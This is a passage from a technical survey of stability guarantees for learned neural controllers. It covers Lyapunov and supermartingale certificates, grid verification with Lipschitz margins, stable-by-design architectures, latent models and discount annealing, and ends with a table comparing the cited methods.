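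A grid has gaps, and Lipschitz constants cover them. A function has Lipschitz constant $\ell$ if its value changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance between two inputs. Let $\ell_V$, $\ell_f$ and $\ell_\pi$ be the constants of $V$, the law of motion and the controller, and let every state lie within $\tau$ of a grid state. Moving from the grid state to its neighbour changes $V(x)$ by at most $\ell_V\tau$. It changes the control by at most $\ell_\pi\tau$, so the next state moves by at most $\ell_f(\ell_\pi+1)\tau$. The verifier therefore demands a larger decrease at each grid state $\tilde x$:

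$$\mathbb{E}[V(\tilde x')] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = \ell_V\big(\ell_f(\ell_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

If every grid state passes, $V$ falls in expectation at all the states in between.

The margin can be much larger than necessary. For the doubling system with $u = -1.5\,x$ and $V = |x|$, the formula gives $K = 2 \times 2.5 + 1 = 6$. The closed loop only halves the state, so $K = 1.5$ would be enough, but bounding $f$ and the controller separately ignores their partial cancellation. At $|x| = 0.2$, $V$ falls by 0.1, so $\tau$ has to be below 0.017. The decrease shrinks towards zero closer to the target, and no grid is fine enough to reach the target itself, so the theorem is about a region rather than a point.

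The verifier also needs the expected value of the neural network $V$, but there is no formula for it. The verifier therefore divides the possible noise values into cells, bounds $V$ from above on each cell with interval arithmetic, and averages the bounds. It doesn't use sampling because that would give only a statistical bound.

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional linear system with a limited control and on an inverted pendulum, both with noise. They considered states whose coordinates' absolute values sum to at most 0.5, and the target region contained those with a sum of at most 0.2. Verification took 559 seconds for the linear system, with $\tau = 0.002$ and roughly 100,000 grid points, and 176 seconds for the pendulum, with $\tau = 0.01$ and roughly 4,000. A cart and pole, which has four state variables, would need about 65 million points at the pendulum's mesh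 size, because the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

On a bounded state space, the theorem also says something about the mean square. A run inside the target region has a squared distance of at most 0.04, and any other run has at most 0.25, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 \le 0.04 + 0.21\,\Pr(\text{the run has not reached } A \text{ by step } k).$$

In the long run the mean square is therefore at most 0.04, though it need not tend to zero. The bound assumes that runs never leave the larger set and never leave $A$ once inside. The verifier does not check either assumption.

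A logical solver can replace the grid. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) use a solver to search for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold on the whole domain. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data. Their solver works with intervals, which limits it to bounded domains and makes it inconclusive near the equilibrium, where $V$ and its decrease both vanish. They therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the search and certify it separately by linearising the system. For noise-free systems, this proves convergence to the equilibrium itself.

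### When runs can leave the target region

For a pendulum with persistent noise, it is unrealistic to assume that no run ever leaves the target region. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, set out to remove the assumption and to learn the controller together with $V$. They assume that no step is longer than some $\Delta$, and require:

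- $V$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ in expectation wherever $V(x) \ge M$.
- Outside $A$, $V(x) \ge M + \ell_V\Delta + \delta$ for some $\delta > 0$.

The set $S$ where $V \le M$ then lies well inside $A$. According to their proof, a run that reaches $S$ has a probability of at most $p = (M + \ell_V\Delta)/(M + \ell_V\Delta + \delta)$ of ever leaving $A$ again. The probability of $N$ departures would then be at most $p^N$, so almost every run would eventually stay in $A$.

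The theorem is false as stated in the preprint. The counterexample is a new calculation, not a published critique, and uses the earlier queue, which grows with probability 0.4 at each step. Let $V(n) = n$, $M = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\ell_V = \Delta = \delta = 1$, and let $A$ be the states with at most two people. Both conditions hold, and $p = 2/3$. But the queue reaches three people infinitely often, and in the long run it has three or more on 30% of steps. The theorem still fails if the queue is capped at 100 people, which makes the state space bounded.

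The argument is mistaken because $p$ bounds only the probability that the run leaves $A$ before it next returns to $S$. The run returns to $S$ infinitely often, and it can leave $A$ after each return.

The conditions still prove something useful about the mean square. From a state $x$, the run needs at least $\mathrm{dist}(x,S)/\Delta$ steps to reach $S$, and on average it needs at most $V(x)/\epsilon$. Hence $V(x) \ge \epsilon\,\mathrm{dist}(x,S)/\Delta$, so $V$ grows at least in proportion to the distance. No step changes $V$ by more than $b = \ell_V\Delta$. Expanding the exponential gives, wherever $V(x) \ge M$ and for any $\eta > 0$,

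$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta V(x')} \mid x\big] \le \Big(1 - \eta\epsilon + \tfrac12\eta^2 b^2 e^{\eta b}\Big)\, e^{\eta V(x)}.$$

For small $\eta$ the bracket is below 1, so the mean of $e^{\eta V}$ stays bounded. The exponential grows faster than the square, so if $A$ is bounded, the loop is mean-square bounded, even on an unlimited state space. This result needs the limit on step length. The noisy loop with multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 has no such limit, and its mean square diverges even though it satisfies Foster's condition.

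Recent papers on these certificates offer guarantees about the probability of events, not about expected squared distance. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) cites versions for reaching a goal while avoiding danger and others for combining separately learned controllers. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns a class of statements about infinite runs that includes "eventually stays in $A$" and "returns to $A$ infinitely often". *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and a certificate together for continuous-time systems with noise. It describes existing discrete-time methods as mostly low-dimensional because they divide the state space into cells.

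### Building part of the proof into the network

A verifier has less to check if the network satisfies some of the conditions for every choice of weights. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, use $V(x) = \|G(x) - G(0)\|^2$, where the architecture of $G$ keeps the distance between any two outputs between $\mu$ and $\ell$ times the distance between the inputs. It follows that

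$$\mu^2\|x\|^2 \le V(x) \le \ell^2\|x\|^2.$$

These are the growth bounds in the quadratic theorem for mean-square stability, so the only remaining step is to show that $V$ decreases. Pauli and Barreau consider only noise-free systems with known equations.

The controller is a linear feedback $-Kx$ plus a correction that acts where the linear part does not make $V$ fall fast enough. Training uses a surrogate, which is the closed loop with its motion altered just enough to make $V$ fall at the required rate. The surrogate is stable whatever the weights are. Training adjusts $V$, the controller and the required rate to bring the real closed loop close to the surrogate.

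They prove that the real loop is locally exponentially stable, again for any weights. This guarantee comes from $K$, which the engineer computes from the known equations. Near the target, the learned correction is of order $\|x\|^2$, too small to affect the result. Global stability requires the gap between the loop and its surrogate to be smaller than the required rate at every state outside a small ball, and someone has to verify this after training. They searched numerically on two systems with two state variables each and found no state where the learned $V$ failed the basic condition for a control Lyapunov function, but they note that this is not a formal certificate.

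### Controllers that are stable by construction

Another approach restricts the search to controllers that all stabilise the system, so the reward is used only to choose among them. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a base controller that already works and an observer, which predicts the next measurement from a model. A learned system $Q$ receives the surprise, which is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and its output is added to the base control. This structure is a nonlinear version of the Youla parameterisation from linear control theory.

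The doubling system shows why it works. Let $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k + w_k$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and base controller $-1.5\,x_k$. The model predicts $2x_{k-1} + u_{k-1}$ for $x_k$, so the surprise at step $k$ is exactly $w_{k-1}$. Let $Q$ multiply it by a number $q$. The closed loop is

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + q\,w_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad \text{with long-run mean square} \quad \sigma^2\Big(1 + \tfrac43(0.5 + q)^2\Big).$$

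The surprise does not depend on what $Q$ does, so there is no feedback loop through $Q$ that could become unstable. Without $Q$, the mean square is $\frac43\sigma^2$. Setting $q = -0.5$ lowers it to $\sigma^2$, the smallest value any controller can reach. With $q = 100$ it is still finite, but it rises to about $13{,}500\,\sigma^2$, so a controller that is stable by construction can still perform badly.

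However, if the model multiplies the state by 2 but the true system multiplies it by 2.2, the surprise becomes $0.2\,x_{k-1} + w_{k-1}$, which depends on the state. The loop is then stable only for $q$ between −5 and 1.5.

In the full method, $Q$ is a recurrent equilibrium network, a neural network with memory that is contracting for every choice of weights. A system is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other exponentially fast. Ordinary gradient methods can therefore train $Q$ without any stability constraint. This works even if the reward has no stabilising effect or the training runs are short. Barbara and colleagues test both situations, in which a method guided by reward alone might select the drifting controller B over the stable controller A.

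They also use networks whose response to inputs has a Lipschitz bound. If the system is linear or the controller sees the full state, the closed loop inherits contraction and the Lipschitz bound from $Q$. If the system is nonlinear, the controller sees only part of the state, and some disturbances are unknown, the closed loop may lose contraction. It then keeps a weaker property: its responses to known inputs contract, and its responses to unknown inputs stay bounded.

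A Lipschitz bound also limits the mean square of the state. Suppose that changing the disturbances changes the state by at most $g$ times as much, with both changes measured by the square root of their summed squares. This bounds the difference between a noisy run and a noise-free run that stays at the target. If the noise has mean square $\sigma^2$, the long-run time average of $\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2$ is therefore at most $g^2\sigma^2$. In the doubling system without $Q$, $g = 2$, so the bound is $4\sigma^2$, three times the true value.

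For linear systems, restricting learning to the Youla parameterisation excludes no linear controller that stabilises the system. Barbara and colleagues prove similar results for some classes of nonlinear systems. The method still requires a base controller that already stabilises the system, which is a demanding requirement. For an unstable linear system with limited force and Gaussian noise, no such controller exists, because none can keep the mean square bounded.

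### Unknown systems with known structure

Hu and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which terms may appear in the equations of motion, but not their coefficients. They write the system as $\dot x = A\,Z(x,u)$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $Z$ is the known list of functions and $A$ is the unknown matrix of coefficients. For a pendulum, the list might contain the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque.

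An experiment records $\dot x$, $x$ and $u$ at several moments. The values of $\dot x$ form the columns of a matrix $X_1$, and the values of $Z$ form the columns of a matrix $Z_0$. Then $X_1 = A Z_0$, and if the rows of $Z_0$ are linearly independent, the data determine $A$ exactly. For the pendulum's three terms, three suitable measurements are enough if they contain no errors. The algorithm then trains a controller and a Lyapunov function for the identified system, and the solver checks them. With imperfect data, the Lyapunov function has to decrease for every $A$ consistent with the measurements.

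The method proves local asymptotic stability. Any set of the form $V(x) \le d$ inside the verified domain is a safe set of starting points. $Z$ can include unnecessary terms, but if it left out a necessary one, such as friction, the certificate would apply to the wrong system. The method doesn't account for random motion.

When the state has many dimensions, even a known list of terms may be too long to work with. In *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) compress the state into a few latent variables, learn how these evolve, and design a controller for this smaller model. Their theorem gives conditions under which that controller also stabilises the original system.

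The compression can discard an unstable motion. Suppose a system has two uncoupled coordinates, $x$, which doubles at each step, and $y$, which halves, and the model keeps only one latent variable. If it keeps $y$, it can predict $y$ perfectly, so a training loss that only compares predicted and actual latent variables can be zero. But a controller that receives only $y$ cannot stop $x$ from growing.

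Lutkus and colleagues therefore also train a decoder to reconstruct the full state from the latent variables predicted several steps ahead. Discarding $x$ then leads to an error that grows with the horizon. Suppose that $y$ starts with 100 times the mean square of $x$. Over steps 0 to 3, discarding $x$ adds $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ units of squared error and discarding $y$ adds about 133, so the best model still discards $x$, the unstable coordinate. Over steps 0 to 4, the totals are 341 and about 133, so the best model keeps $x$.

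For noise-free linear systems, a suitable controller designed for the latent model provably stabilises the original system if the horizon is long enough and there are enough latent variables to represent all the non-decaying motions. The learner needs measurements of the full state but not the system's equations. At every horizon, the loss without reconstruction provably has minimisers that discard unstable motions.

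Their experiment goes beyond the theorem by simulating a nonlinear flexible arm with 40 state variables and one unstable bending motion near the upright position. They trained both kinds of model on 2,000 two-second runs. When the arm started with sections bent up to 122° from upright, the controller from the reconstructing model brought it back up. With the controller from the other model, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the nonlinear arm is stable from a whole set of starting points.

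### Raising the discount factor in stages

Zhang and Jia prove mean-square stability itself, for linear systems with unknown matrices. In continuous time, with $dW$ the increment of Brownian motion, the system is

$$dx = (Ax + Bu)\,dt + (Cx + Du)\,dW.$$

They discount the cost at time $t$ by $e^{-2\alpha t}$, so lowering $\alpha$ corresponds to raising $\gamma$. The rescaled state $e^{-\alpha t}x$ follows the same equation with $A - \alpha I$ in place of $A$. Discounting therefore acts like extra damping, as the factor $\sqrt\gamma$ did in discrete time.

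With enough damping, the system needs no control at all. The algorithm starts with the gain $K = 0$ and any

$$\alpha_0 > \tfrac12\big(\lambda_{\max}(A + A^\top) + \|C\|^2\big),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. It then improves the gain by policy iteration, lowers $\alpha$ a little, and repeats. The current gain has to keep working after each reduction. In the Lyapunov inequality, lowering $\alpha$ by $\Delta\alpha$ adds $2\Delta\alpha\,P$ to a matrix that was at most $-Q$, where $Q$ is the weight on the state in the cost. The sum stays negative if $2\Delta\alpha\,P$ is smaller than $Q$. Bounding $P$ by the cost $J_\alpha(K)$ gives an explicit rule:

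$$\Delta\alpha \le \frac{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_0)\,\lambda_{\min}(Q)}{2J_\alpha(K)}\cdot\frac{\zeta-1}{\zeta}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, $\Sigma_0$ is the second-moment matrix of the starting states and $\zeta > 1$ is the factor by which a reduction may raise the cost. Zhang and Jia prove that $\alpha$ reaches zero after finitely many reductions. With no damping left, the gain stabilises the true system.

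As a scalar example, let $dx = (x + u)\,dt + x\,dW$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$, $\Sigma_0 = 1$ and $\zeta = 2$. A controller $u = Kx$ is mean-square stable when $2(1 + K) + 1 < 0$, which requires $K < -1.5$. At $\alpha = 2$ the optimal gain is −0.62, which is far too weak. If each stage is solved exactly and $\alpha$ is reduced by the largest permitted amount, the fifth stage gives −1.71, the first gain that stabilises the true system. After 13 reductions $\alpha$ is zero and the gain is −3.16.

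Zhang and Jia's own example of a first-stage gain that fails has two state variables, $x$ and $y$, and $\alpha_0 = 29$. The gain fails, but so would any other controller. Completing the square in $u$, as in the uncertainty threshold calculation, shows that the expectation of $6x^2 + 4xy + y^2$ grows at least as fast as $e^{0.8t}$ under any control, so the system violates the paper's assumption that a stabilising gain exists. The scalar example does show that a first-stage gain can fail when a stabilising gain exists, and the theorem is unaffected.

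The intermediate gains come with no guarantees for the true system, which may even become unstable for a while, as in de Brusse and colleagues' two-dimensional example. The proof still holds because every step concerns the damped system, but a real machine might fail during the early stages. Zhang and Jia's algorithm reduces this risk because it can learn from data collected with another controller.

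### Convergence to a neighbourhood

Reinforcement learning often brings a system close to its target but leaves it oscillating there. Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* that reinforcement learning algorithms typically guarantee only practical stability, meaning convergence to a neighbourhood of the target. Despite the title, the systems they analyse are noise-free, and the only randomness is in the controllers during training.

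Either of two small errors in a network can keep the state from converging to zero. In the doubling system $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$, the controller $u = -1.5\,x + 0.01$ is slightly offset at zero, so the state settles at 0.02. The controller $u = -2x - 0.01\tanh(120x)$ is too steep near zero. Each step multiplies very small states by about −1.2, and the state ends up alternating between about 0.0066 and −0.0066. With cost $x^2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this oscillation adds only about 0.004 to the total discounted cost, so removing it would barely improve the training objective.

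Quartz and colleagues correct both errors. During training, the learner collects data near the target, fits a local linear model and computes the optimal gain for that model. The training loss penalises the difference between this gain and the controller's slope at zero. The slope needs to be only approximately right; in the doubling system, any gain between 1 and 3 works. After training, they replace random actions with their mean and subtract the controller's output at zero, because the target is an equilibrium only if that output is exactly zero. They report that a solver confirmed asymptotic stability for the learned controllers.

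Other methods aim only to bring the state into a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In *On stabilizing reinforcement learning without Lyapunov functions*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and Malaniya (2022) assume that the engineer already has a stabilising backup controller. Their algorithm checks at every step whether the critic's estimate of future cost has fallen by a required amount. If it hasn't, the backup controller acts and the algorithm refits the critic. For noise-free systems, they prove that a run starting in a given ball enters a smaller target ball within a bounded time, if the controller updates its action often enough and the critic can represent a Lyapunov function of the backup controller. For a fixed required decrease, the target ball cannot be arbitrarily small, because the estimated cost cannot fall by that amount when it is already near its minimum.

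Only one row of the table below proves mean-square stability, and it is limited to linear systems.

| Work | Notion proved | Region | Knowledge required | Largest system described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | Almost sure convergence to a region | Whole bounded state space | Equations, noise distribution, a region that runs cannot leave | 2 states |
| Ansaripour and colleagues | Recurrence and mean-square boundedness; the stronger published claim fails | Whole state space | Equations, noise distribution, maximum step length | Inverted pendulum, 2 states |
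| Pauli and Barreau | Local exponential stability; global asymptotic stability if a further check succeeds | Small ball, or every state | Equations without noise | 2 states |
| Barbara and colleagues | Contraction and Lipschitz bounds, or a weaker version | Wherever the base controller and observer have the assumed properties | Base controller and observer | Simulated learning tasks |
| Hu and colleagues | Local asymptotic stability | Part of a bounded domain | Possible terms in the equations, measured rates of change | Simulated examples |
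| Lutkus and colleagues | Asymptotic stability of linear systems | Every state | Linearity, full state measurements | 40 states, nonlinear and outside the theorem |
| Zhang and Jia | Mean-square stability | Every state | Linearity, existence of a stabilising gain | 2 states |
| Quartz and colleagues | Asymptotic stability, checked by a solver | Part of a bounded domain | Data near the target; the solver check needs a model | Simulated high-dimensional systems |
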